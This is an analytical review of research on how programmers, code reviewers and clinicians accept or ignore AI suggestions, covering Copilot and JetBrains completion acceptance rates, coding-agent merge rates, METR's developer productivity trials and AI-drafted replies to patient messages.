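Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, counted how many completions got through each stage. They worked at GitHub and studied 2,047 people who had answered a survey while trying out Copilot before its general release. These are the averages per user over four weeks in early 2022:

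| Stage | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Moments when a completion seemed appropriate | 13,085 |
| Completions shown | 1,872 |
| Completions accepted | 504 |
| Mostly unchanged ten minutes later | 382 |
| Completely unchanged ten minutes later | 241 |

Programmers accepted 504 of 1,872 completions, or 27%. Within ten minutes, they had deleted or heavily rewritten about a quarter of the completions they accepted. A completion counts as heavily rewritten if the programmer changed at least a third of its text.

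De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), who work at JetBrains, report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that the company's editors show only 31% of the completions the model generates. Most of the others no longer fit by the time they are ready, because the programmer has typed something else. Programmers accept 31% of the completions shown, or about 10% of those generated.

Companies also distinguish between ways of turning a completion down, although the acceptance rate counts them all as failures. JetBrains counts a completion as cancelled if the programmer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, because these actions are more likely to show annoyance than continuing to type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) likewise separates suggestions that the user explicitly dismisses from those that the user ignores.

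There is no standard time for checking whether accepted code is still in place. Copilot's developers now count the characters that remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Google checks after half an hour, when 54% of the characters from its ordinary code completion remain, according to *Smart Paste* (2025), which describes a Google tool that corrects newly pasted code. GitHub's *Research*, on a trial at the consulting firm Accenture, gives a figure of 88% but does not specify a time, so the two figures cannot show whose suggestions last longer.

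### Reported acceptance rates

Most published acceptance rates for Copilot date from 2022 to 2024 and describe models that GitHub has since replaced. The original source for the 2022 rate of 26% is GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, a product page with an FAQ. The news site ITPro reported the same number in *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* when Copilot went on general sale in June 2022.

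*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) has the largest sample, with records from 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average. ITPro's *GitHub*, a news report on the same research, breaks this rate down by how long people had used the tool.

Two companies have published their own figures. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 400 developers at the business-data company. Meta reported in 2023 that its programmers accepted 22% of suggestions from an in-house tool, which wrote 8% of their code.

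Newer figures come mainly from other tools. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that acceptance of suggestions from a company's in-house assistant rose from 4.7% to 38% in six months. That assistant also has a chat mode, so the rate doesn't cover only completions. GitHub has recently published changes in acceptance rates rather than the rates themselves. In October 2025 it announced a model with a 12% higher acceptance rate, which would raise a rate of 30% to about 34%.

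| Period | Tool and sample | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Copilot, 2,047 survey respondents (Ziegler and colleagues) | Accepted out of shown | 27% |
| June 2022 | Copilot at its launch (GitHub) | Accepted out of shown | 26% |
| 2022–23 | Copilot, 934,533 users (Dohmke and colleagues; ITPro) | Accepted out of shown, by months of use | 28.9% in months 1–3, 32.1% in months 4–6, near 34% in month 6 |
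| 2023 | Meta's in-house tool | Accepted out of shown | 22% |
| 2024 | Copilot at Accenture (GitHub) | Suggestions accepted | About 30% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Copilot at Zoominfo, over 400 developers (Bakal and colleagues) | Suggestions accepted; lines accepted | 33%; 20% |
| 2025 | In-house assistant with chat (*Intuition to Evidence*) | Generated code accepted | 38% after six months |
| 2025 | Google's tool for pasted code (*Smart Paste*) | Suggested corrections accepted | 45% |
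| 2025–26 | JetBrains code completion (de Moor and colleagues) | Accepted with Tab out of shown | 31% |

The two figures for Zoominfo differ because one counts suggestions and the other counts lines. Together they imply that the accepted suggestions were about half as long as the rejected ones. Some of the difference may come from suggestions that developers only partly accepted, since these count in full towards the 33%.

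The 33% acceptance rate is also slightly higher than the rate for any of Zoominfo's dozen main programming languages, probably because it is an average of daily rates. Zoominfo's developers usually accept a larger share of suggestions at weekends, and the average gives those days the same weight as busier weekdays.

Dohmke and colleagues interpret the rise over the first six months as programmers learning to use Copilot, but two other explanations are possible. People who found the tool useless probably stopped using it, leaving keener users in the later months. The tool was also changing. In February 2023 GitHub announced an improved model and a small program that offered fewer suggestions when they seemed likely to disrupt the programmer, using signals such as whether the programmer had accepted the last one. By June Copilot was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model.

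### The comparison with 27% to 46%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their support agents with software developers, who they say use 27% to 46% of Copilot's recommendations. Those figures measure how much of developers' code Copilot wrote, not how many of its suggestions they accepted. In the announcement they cite, GitHub wrote that Copilot generated more than 27% of developers' code files on average in June 2022 and an average of 46% of their code in February 2023. The February figure for Java was 61%.

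Suppose a programmer sees 100 completions and accepts 30, for an acceptance rate of 30%. If each accepted completion is 40 characters long, the tool has written 1,200 characters. At that same acceptance rate, the share of AI-written code is 50% if the programmer types another 1,200 characters by hand, and 10% if the programmer types 10,800.

In general, the share of AI-written code is

S = anl / (anl + t)

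where n is the number of completions shown, a the acceptance rate, l the average length of an accepted completion and t the amount of code that the programmer types. A toolmaker can increase the share by showing more completions or longer ones, even if the acceptance rate stays the same or falls. This is how Meta's tool could have an acceptance rate of 22% and write only 8% of the code.

The acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of code written by AI because the two figures for Copilot were almost identical at its launch. GitHub's product page stated, in consecutive sentences, that users accepted 26% of completions and that Copilot generated more than 27% of their code files. By 2023 the reported share of AI-written code had reached 46%, while the acceptance rate was still about 30%.

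The support agents' 38% is above Copilot's acceptance rate, which ranged from 26% at launch to nearly 34% among people in their sixth month of use. This does not show that the agents were more willing to take advice, because their rate includes near-copies typed by hand and the acceptance rate does not.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much more a programmer produces. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) cites laboratory experiments in which AI made programmers 21% to 55% faster at a task. If they use AI for 30% of their work, the estimated overall gain is only 6.3% to 16.5%.

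### Withholding suggestions

Hiding weak completions raises the acceptance rate, as it did for Cursor, but in practice filters also hide some completions that programmers would have accepted. Suppose programmers accept 300 of 1,000 completions, a rate of 30%. The toolmaker then hides 400, including 20 that programmers would have accepted. Programmers now accept 280 of the remaining 600, so the rate rises to 47% even though they accept less code.

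Whether hiding the 400 completions helps the programmer depends on how long each one takes to check. If each accepted completion saves 60 seconds and each check takes 5, hiding them saves 2,000 seconds of checking and loses 1,200 seconds of help. If each check takes 2 seconds, hiding them saves only 800 seconds and still loses 1,200. The break-even point is 3 seconds per check, and the acceptance rate is 47% however long a check takes.

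In this example, programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden completions, which is a realistic level of accuracy. De Moor and colleagues cite two systems with similar results. Mozannar and others' system hid a quarter of generated completions, and programmers would have rejected 95% of those it hid. Sun and others' system blocked a fifth of requests for completions, and 97.4% of the blocked requests would have produced nothing helpful.

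JetBrains tested two such systems on its own users. A "trigger" decides whether to ask the language model for a completion at all, using information such as how fast the programmer is typing. A "filter" acts later and can also use information about the finished completion. Both learned from records of which completions programmers had accepted. In each test, some users had the system and others did not:

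| System and language | Users | Change in acceptance rate | Change in cancellation rate | Change in share of code from completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

Changes are relative to the other group, and an asterisk marks those that could be due to chance. With the filter, the acceptance rate rose by a third to a half, but completions supplied a smaller share of the code in all three languages. None of these decreases is statistically significant on its own, but they are consistent with each other and with the small but clearer decrease in the much larger trigger test. The filter also applied fixed rules, such as hiding code that would not compile, so the effects cannot all be attributed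 to the trained model.

During the test, the trigger blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, yet the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think that users changed how they worked with the tool, which created more occasions for completions. Calculations like the one above can therefore be wrong, because they assume that programmers' behavior stays the same.

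Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) found a larger increase in acceptance in a trial at a research centre in Saint Petersburg, which they report in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*. Their filter uses signs such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, but not the code itself, to estimate the chance that a developer will accept a suggestion. It blocks the request if that chance is 10% or less. Before they introduced the filter, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%.

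Blocking requests can explain less than two-thirds of the increase. At the old rate, developers would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190 suggestions. Even if the filter had let all 403 through, the new rate would have been only 28%. Fewer interruptions may also have made developers more receptive, or developers may have got used to the tool or moved on to different tasks. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because it compared two periods without random assignment and only nine people used the tool regularly.

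*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used much more data, 66,329 suggestions recorded at a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, if suggestions came less often and if there was less code before the cursor. A simple neural network trained on such facts predicted their decisions with 92% accuracy on a sample balanced between accepted and rejected suggestions. The reported improvement over a large language model implies that the language model was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance.

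The two most important predictors were the version of the code editor and the developer's own past acceptance rate, neither of which describes the suggestion. The network can therefore predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion without information about the code's quality. Developers on older versions accepted more suggestions, although the company told the researchers that newer versions tended to come with newer models. This difference between versions could disappear with the next update, which would make the version number a poor predictor.

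Even the way an editor displays suggestions affects how many are dismissed. After a programmer ignored a completion, Copilot sometimes showed it again in a different form. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that the number of dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% when Copilot's developers stopped this without changing the model.

Ziegler and colleagues point out an even simpler way to raise the acceptance rate, which is to cut each completion in half and offer the halves one after the other. If programmers accept 300 of 1,000 first halves and then all 300 second halves, they have accepted 600 of 1,300 suggestions. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the accepted code is the same.

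### Acceptance and perceived productivity

The acceptance rate became the standard measure of code completion largely because of the survey by Ziegler and colleagues. They emailed 17,420 Copilot users and asked how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." They averaged each person's answers into a score for perceived productivity, then checked which figures in the usage records best predicted it.

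| Measure from the usage records | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Completions accepted, out of those shown | 0.24 |
| Completions mostly unchanged after ten minutes, out of those shown | 0.22 |
| Completions completely unchanged after ten minutes, out of those shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Completions completely unchanged after ten minutes, out of those accepted | 0.00 |

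Acceptance rate correlated more strongly with how productive people felt than any measure of how long the code survived. People who kept more of the code they accepted felt no more productive than people who soon changed it.

This surprised the researchers, but they offer a sensible explanation. A rough draft that the programmer rewrites can be more useful than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. Someone who accepts ten lines to see how to call an unfamiliar library, and then replaces most of them, may have avoided searching the documentation, even though the completion would count as a failure when measured by how much of its code survives.

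The survey measured how productive programmers felt rather than how much they produced, so it does not show that those who accept more completions produce more. A programmer who likes the tool may accept more of its suggestions and also rate it higher, even if it does not increase their output. The correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity was also only 0.24, which leaves about 94% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that a programmer with a faulty Tab key might accept 80% of completions without being any more productive.

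The survey also doesn't show that survival is a worse measure of output than acceptance, because Ziegler and colleagues tested both measures only against people's opinions. If programmers lose time deleting bad completions but don't notice the loss, survival could predict their real output better than acceptance does and still do worse in this comparison.

People's estimates of their own productivity can be wrong in either direction. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) found that programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server 55.8% faster than those without it, but participants estimated the gain at 35% on average. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker and others in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

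Later writers have treated the survey result as stronger than it was. De Moor and colleagues write that acceptance "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity, which overstates a correlation of 0.24. Bakal and colleagues adopted the acceptance rate as Zoominfo's measure of success, on GitHub's recommendation. Dohmke and colleagues went furthest, describing the 30% acceptance rate as "representing real productivity gains" and its rise over six months as growth in Copilot's effect on productivity. Their records show that people accepted more completions, but not that they finished more work.

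Experiments on the effect of access are better evidence. Accenture's trial gave Copilot to a random group of developers, who accepted about 30% of its suggestions. GitHub, which sells Copilot, reported that they submitted 8.69% more pull requests (sets of changes sent to colleagues for review). It gave no margin of error, but the result is close to other estimates. *Who is using AI to code?* cites two studies of gradual Copilot rollouts, which found 6% more merged pull requests and 5.5% more commits (saved sets of changes). Access to Copilot seems to raise output modestly, even though programmers reject most of its suggestions. These results don't show how much more programmers would produce if they accepted more suggestions.

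### Experience, language and time of day

Less active programmers accept a larger share of completions. Dohmke and colleagues divided Copilot users into fifths by their GitHub activity before they got the tool. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of completions and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%. At first, new support agents also followed a larger share of suggestions than experienced ones, by a similar margin.

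Activity on GitHub is a rough measure of experience, since a veteran whose employer keeps its code elsewhere looks like a beginner. Dohmke and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers gain more from Copilot, but this again assumes that acceptance measures the gain. The acceptance rate would be the same whether beginners accept more because they have more to learn from the suggestions or because they are worse at spotting bad ones.

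Differences between programming languages are larger. At Zoominfo, acceptance ranged from about 14% to 32%. It was around 30% for the four most-used languages (TypeScript, Java, Python and JavaScript) and lower for HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL. Bakal and colleagues say they do not know why. In the GitHub survey sample, programmers accepted more completions in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript.

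The programming language may matter less than how the tool fits into the work. SQL, a language for querying databases, had a low acceptance rate at Zoominfo, but Google's tool for correcting pasted code had a higher rate in an SQL editor (49%) than in the notebook program Colab (35%). Google used the same model in both, and its engineers suspect that the complicated layout of notebooks lowered the rate there. At Zoominfo, developers in two editors accepted similar shares of suggestions, but those using VS Code accepted about 50% more of the suggested lines.

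Ziegler and colleagues also found that Copilot users in the United States accepted 23.5% of completions at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours. All three figures are below the 27% for survey respondents, partly because respondents accepted slightly more completions than other users.

Acceptance rates rise at weekends mainly because different people are programming. The researchers compared each person's usual hours with the time at which a completion appeared, and found that the time by itself made very little difference. People who mostly coded at weekends accepted more completions in general, and everyone accepted fewer when working at a time that was unusual for them, so an office programmer was less likely to accept a completion on a Sunday. The change in who is programming may also be why Zoominfo's rates go up at weekends.

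### Whether programmers ignore the right completions

Most of the recorded reasons for ignoring completions are sensible. Developers in the study by Jiang and colleagues complained about suggestions that arrived too slowly or so often that they broke concentration. Al Awad and colleagues found that people typing fast with few pauses were less likely to accept suggestions. A programmer who already knows the next line gains little from stopping to read even a correct prediction of it.

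Programmers may also reject a suggestion because they know something the tool doesn't, for example that their team has just decided to change how it bills customers. At Zoominfo, developers said that Copilot struggled with logic specific to the company's business.

Programmers also seem to accept some completions they should reject. In the records of accepted code, they deleted or heavily rewrote about a quarter of completions within ten minutes of accepting them. Some of those were useful drafts, but others were probably mistakes that took time to undo. These cases are the closest evidence of over-reliance in the data, and a campaign to raise acceptance could easily produce more of them.

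None of these studies graded the ignored completions, so the share that programmers were right to ignore is unknown. The editor also records what the programmer wrote instead, so toolmakers could estimate this share by comparing each ignored completion with the code in the same place an hour later. If the two match, the completion was correct and would at most have saved some typing. If the programmer wrote something different that passed the tests, ignoring the completion was probably harmless or right. The most interesting cases would be those where the programmer wrote code that failed and later replaced it with the tool's original suggestion.

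Without such a check, filters that learn from acceptance treat the programmer's choice as correct, which is reasonable unless the programmer rejects good code out of distrust. Both Al Awad and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found that past acceptance was among the best predictors of future acceptance, so their systems would tend to show fewer suggestions to people who had turned many down. A sceptical programmer would then have fewer chances to discover that the tool had improved. The acceptance rate would also rise as the filter hid suggestions that were likely to be rejected, and the company might mistake this for growing trust in the tool.

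## Programmers and coding agents

A code completion fills in one or a few lines at a time, whereas a coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. The agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and uses error messages to correct the code. The programmer can then review the finished change and submit it as a pull request, which colleagues merge into the project or close.

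### The cost of checking a whole change

Programmers who use agents get fewer but much larger suggestions. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests for code that sets up servers, networks and access rights. The median pull request changed 302 lines in 8 files when developers submitted an agent's work under their own names, compared with 71 lines in 4 files when there was no trace of an agent.

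A 300-line change takes minutes or hours to check, and the developer has already spent time describing the task. Suppose a good change saves 60 minutes, and writing the request and reviewing the result take 20. Even if the developer never accepts a bad change, one in three changes must be good to break even. For completions that save 60 seconds and take 5 seconds to check, one in twelve is enough.

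Developers can also use part of a change. They may rewrite half of it, ask the agent to revise it, or reject it but copy one useful function into their own version. An acceptance rate counts each of these as a success or a failure, although most are in between.

### METR's trial in 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI coding tools save time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive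 just by writing longer code or splitting their work into more pull requests.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They used its chat and agent features, but worked alongside the AI more than they would with today's autonomous agents.

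Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' forecasts. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% before they started, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The 13 developers whose usage records METR could collect accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. That figure is probably a share of lines of code, which is what the records contain, and it is not directly comparable with the 38% of suggestions that support agents followed. Still, a moderate rate accompanied a 15% gain in productivity for the support agents and a loss of time for the developers.

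Accepted code often needed more work. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Developers could also lose time on code they rejected. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. Developers using AI also spent time writing prompts, but they spent less time coding and looking things up than without it. Checking took substantial time, but it does not explain the whole slowdown.

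The developers could have avoided the slowdown by not using the tool. Becker and colleagues suggest that they overused it because they thought it was helping. An acceptance rate doesn't measure this mistake, because developers decide to ask for help before there is anything to accept or reject.

The developers also had *private information*. For example, they knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, and they found it hard to give the model all of this context. AI seemed to slow them down more on familiar kinds of task, where they needed less help. The result may therefore not apply to people working on small new projects or in code they don't know.

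The developers also cared about things other than time. Some found working with AI less tiring. When they could use AI, the developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work. Some of that code may have been useful extra work, although developers who said AI had led them to do more than planned were slowed down less than the others.

### Evidence from later tools

The 2025 slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects developers' speed. In a February update on a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI this time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

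METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the real gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Holding back a task that a developer expects to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it removes the kind of case in which AI helps most. Lower pay than in the first trial ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have put people off. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

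*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data to estimate how much this selection might matter. The overall speedup is about 6%, but rises to 20% under assumptions about the missing tasks and developers chosen to favour AI.

Developers report far larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed may rise more than value because AI can make it quick to build things that were hardly worth building, such as an elaborate dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in the first trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

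The research group Epoch AI looked at finished work instead. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours unaided. The estimates depend on the AI models' judgement and leave out abandoned work, but they suggest some developers now gain far more than anyone in the 2025 trial seemed to.

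### How often projects merge agents' work

Researchers can study agents on GitHub, where many pull requests are public. Much of this research uses the AIDev dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents up to August 2025. The usual measure is the merge rate, the share of pull requests that projects merge.

Two studies of popular projects show how much this rate varies. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, included only pull requests on which a person had commented, in projects that at least 500 GitHub users had starred. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, covered Python projects with more than 100 stars, up to November 2025. Their counts give these merge rates for closed pull requests:

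| Agent | Peralta and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 71% | 90% |
| Cursor | 71% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 61% | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 59% | 69% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% |
| All five | 63% | 77% |

Cursor matches Codex in one study and is 36 percentage points behind it in the other. Because the results vary this much between samples, the table is a poor guide to which agent writes the best code.

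The type of task also matters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects generally merged narrow, well-defined changes more often than those that required a broad understanding of the software. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Qi, Li and colleagues studied 1,262 changes meant to make programs faster or less wasteful. Projects merged 57% of those they had closed.

How agents' work compares with humans' depends on which projects are in the sample. In the infrastructure study, Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 87.4% of pull requests in which developers submitted an agent's work under their own names, and 78.9% of those with no trace of an agent. Within the same project, however, the merge rate for agent-written pull requests was 4.0 percentage points lower. The difference reverses because developers tend to use agents in projects that merge a larger share of pull requests.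 Projects where developers used agents merged 86.2% of human pull requests, while other projects merged 75.6%.

Pull requests openly attributed to an agent did even worse. Projects merged 76.3% of them, and within the same project the merge rate was 10.4 percentage points lower than for pull requests written by people.

### What merge rates leave out

Merge rates leave out the changes that developers discard before submitting. If a developer asks an agent for ten changes, discards five, submits the rest and gets four merged, the merge rate is 80%, even though the team used only 40% of the agent's changes. If the developer had submitted all ten and the same four had been merged, the merge rate would have been 40%.

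Merge rates differ between agents partly because some pull requests are opened earlier in the work than others. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found merge rates of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Developers usually refine Codex's work in private before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens one early and revises it in public. When the researchers excluded pull requests still marked as drafts, Copilot's rate rose to 93.1%.

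Merge rates for the same agent can differ depending on who submits the change. Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's pull requests when a developer submitted the work and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request itself. A developer who submits the work has probably checked it first, so some bad changes never reach the project.

Merged code may also differ from what the agent first wrote. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7%, reviewers added changes. The share was 59% for Copilot but below 1% for Codex, which fits the difference between public and private revision. Qi and colleagues cite research by Watanabe and others in which nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests were merged only after human revision. The true extent of rewriting is hard to know because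 the public record doesn't include what developers changed before submitting.

Merged code may also be deleted later. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of records from 400 developers who used AI in their code editor and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more, so the amount they wrote overstates how much they kept.

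Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may start with the easy ones. For example, projects might merge 90% of easy changes and 60% of hard ones, whether an agent or a human wrote them. If 80% of the agents' tasks were easy but only 40% of the humans' were, the agents' merge rate would be 84% and the humans' 72%, even though the agents were no better at either kind of task.

Barrak and colleagues tried to adjust for this by comparing changes of the same type, such as creating a new module or fixing a bug. In the sample they used for this comparison, agents' changes were still less likely to be merged than human changes in the same project, by almost the same margin as before the adjustment. But two bug fixes can differ greatly in difficulty, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the bias.

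### Whether reviewers reject the right changes

A rejected pull request is weak evidence that the agent's code was bad. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests. Only 35.7% showed clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the code did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as when someone had already made the same change or the pull request was only a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation.

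Some rejected work may still have been useful. Barrak and colleagues reviewed 60 unmerged pull requests by agents and found that other pull requests had replaced 12 of them. The developer may have reused code from the first attempt, in which case the merge rate counts a single piece of work as one failure and one success.

Dislike of AI could explain some rejections, since projects were less willing to merge work that was openly an agent's. But only 4 of the 60 closures were explicitly about an agent having produced the work. Developers may also have more carefully checked the changes they submitted under their own names. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to show reviewers identical code under different names.

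In March, METR (2026) published a test that rules out a direct bias against AI, because the reviewers weren't told who had written the changes. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes by AI models for old, real problems in three projects. Most of the changes had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem.

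The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the same projects had merged in the past, so some of the AI changes they rejected were probably acceptable too. The models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had no chance to respond to feedback, so many of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of revision.

Qi and colleagues also ran some of the code to see whether it improved performance as much as promised. Of 23 rejected changes, only 6 did. Of 30 merged changes, 18 did, 3 improved performance by less than promised, and 9 made no significant improvement or made performance worse. Fourteen of the merged changes also made the program behave differently on inputs that the tests did not cover.

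These results suggest that reviewers can tell good changes from bad ones to some extent, but still merge many that do not work as promised. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the researchers chose rejected changes that reported a measurement and merged changes that altered a test. They also ran each rejected change only three times, mostly on workloads an agent had built. The merged changes are the clearer evidence of *over-reliance*, since at least 9 of the 30 failed to do what they were merged to do.

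Reviewers seem to have relied more on experience with the agent than on evidence about the particular change. Projects merged 31% to 37% of changes from agents with little or no history of success in that project, and 70% from those with a good record. Adding tests did not make a merge more likely. Trusting a good record is a sensible way to save checking time, but reviewers can then miss a bad change from an agent that is usually right.

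Agents now do much of the reviewing as well. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, 58% had reviews only from other agents and 8% had reviews only from people. Someone may have read the code without leaving a comment. But if a person merges a change because a reviewing agent approved it, the merge rate measures trust in that agent as much as in the one that wrote the code.

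## Doctors, drafted replies and medication alerts

Doctors can use AI to answer patients' messages, much as the support agents did. A patient writes through the hospital's website, a language model drafts a reply, and the doctor decides whether to use it. In American hospitals, doctors and nurses have used about one draft in five as a starting point, a smaller share than the share of suggestions that support agents or programmers follow. Doctors also receive automatic warnings about risky prescriptions, an older kind of suggestion. Researchers have had experts check whether doctors were right to ignore some of these warnings.

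### How many drafts clinicians use

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote each draft from the patient's message, a few facts from the medical record and the notes of the last visit. Clinicians could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply", and the researchers counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked the first, however much they then rewrote.

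By this measure clinicians' individual rates averaged 20%, while the rate over all replies with a draft available was about 14%.

| Group | Drafts used per person | Replies with a draft available, per person | Average of individual rates | Rate over all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors and advanced practitioners | 9.9 | 78.5 | 15% | 13% |
| Primary care nurses | 5.0 | 97.0 | 11% | 5% |
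| Primary care pharmacists | 5.1 | 17.4 | 44% | 29% |
| Gastroenterology doctors and advanced practitioners | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24% | 9% |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 45.0 | 191.1 | 29% | 24% |
| Everyone | 8.6 | 59.4 | 20% | 14% |

Ten gastroenterology nurses accounted for about a third of all the drafts used. The figures for the four primary care nurses and eight pharmacists are less reliable because there were so few of them. Individuals within each group also differed widely.

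Later studies have found similar rates in some places and much higher ones in others. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved its instructions to the model. The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages never got an answer. The 19.4% is presumably a share of answered messages, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, staff used only about 4% of all the drafts.

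At a Dutch university hospital in 2024, clinicians started from an AI draft in 58% of 919 replies. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) compared the drafts with what clinicians sent. The final text matched at least a tenth of the draft in only 43% of the replies that began with one, or 25% of all replies. That count may be too strict, because by a second measure of word overlap, even the replies below the threshold typically shared 58% of their words with the draft, compared with 16% for replies started from blank.

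Use of the drafts varied even more between specialties in the Dutch hospital than between professions at Stanford. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%. All specialties used the same instructions to the model, and these instructions may have suited some kinds of question better than others.

### Why clinicians ignore drafts

Some drafts lack information that the doctor has. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from San Diego of a patient who wrote about knee and elbow pain. The draft suggested that an X-ray might be necessary. The doctor kept the opening sentence about the knee, but told the patient that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. If use were measured by clicks,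 this draft would count as used, although the doctor rejected its medical advice.

Another San Diego doctor used drafts most when covering for colleagues, whose patients were less familiar. This fits the idea that doctors ignore drafts partly because they have *private information*, since a doctor who has never met a patient knows little beyond what is in the record.

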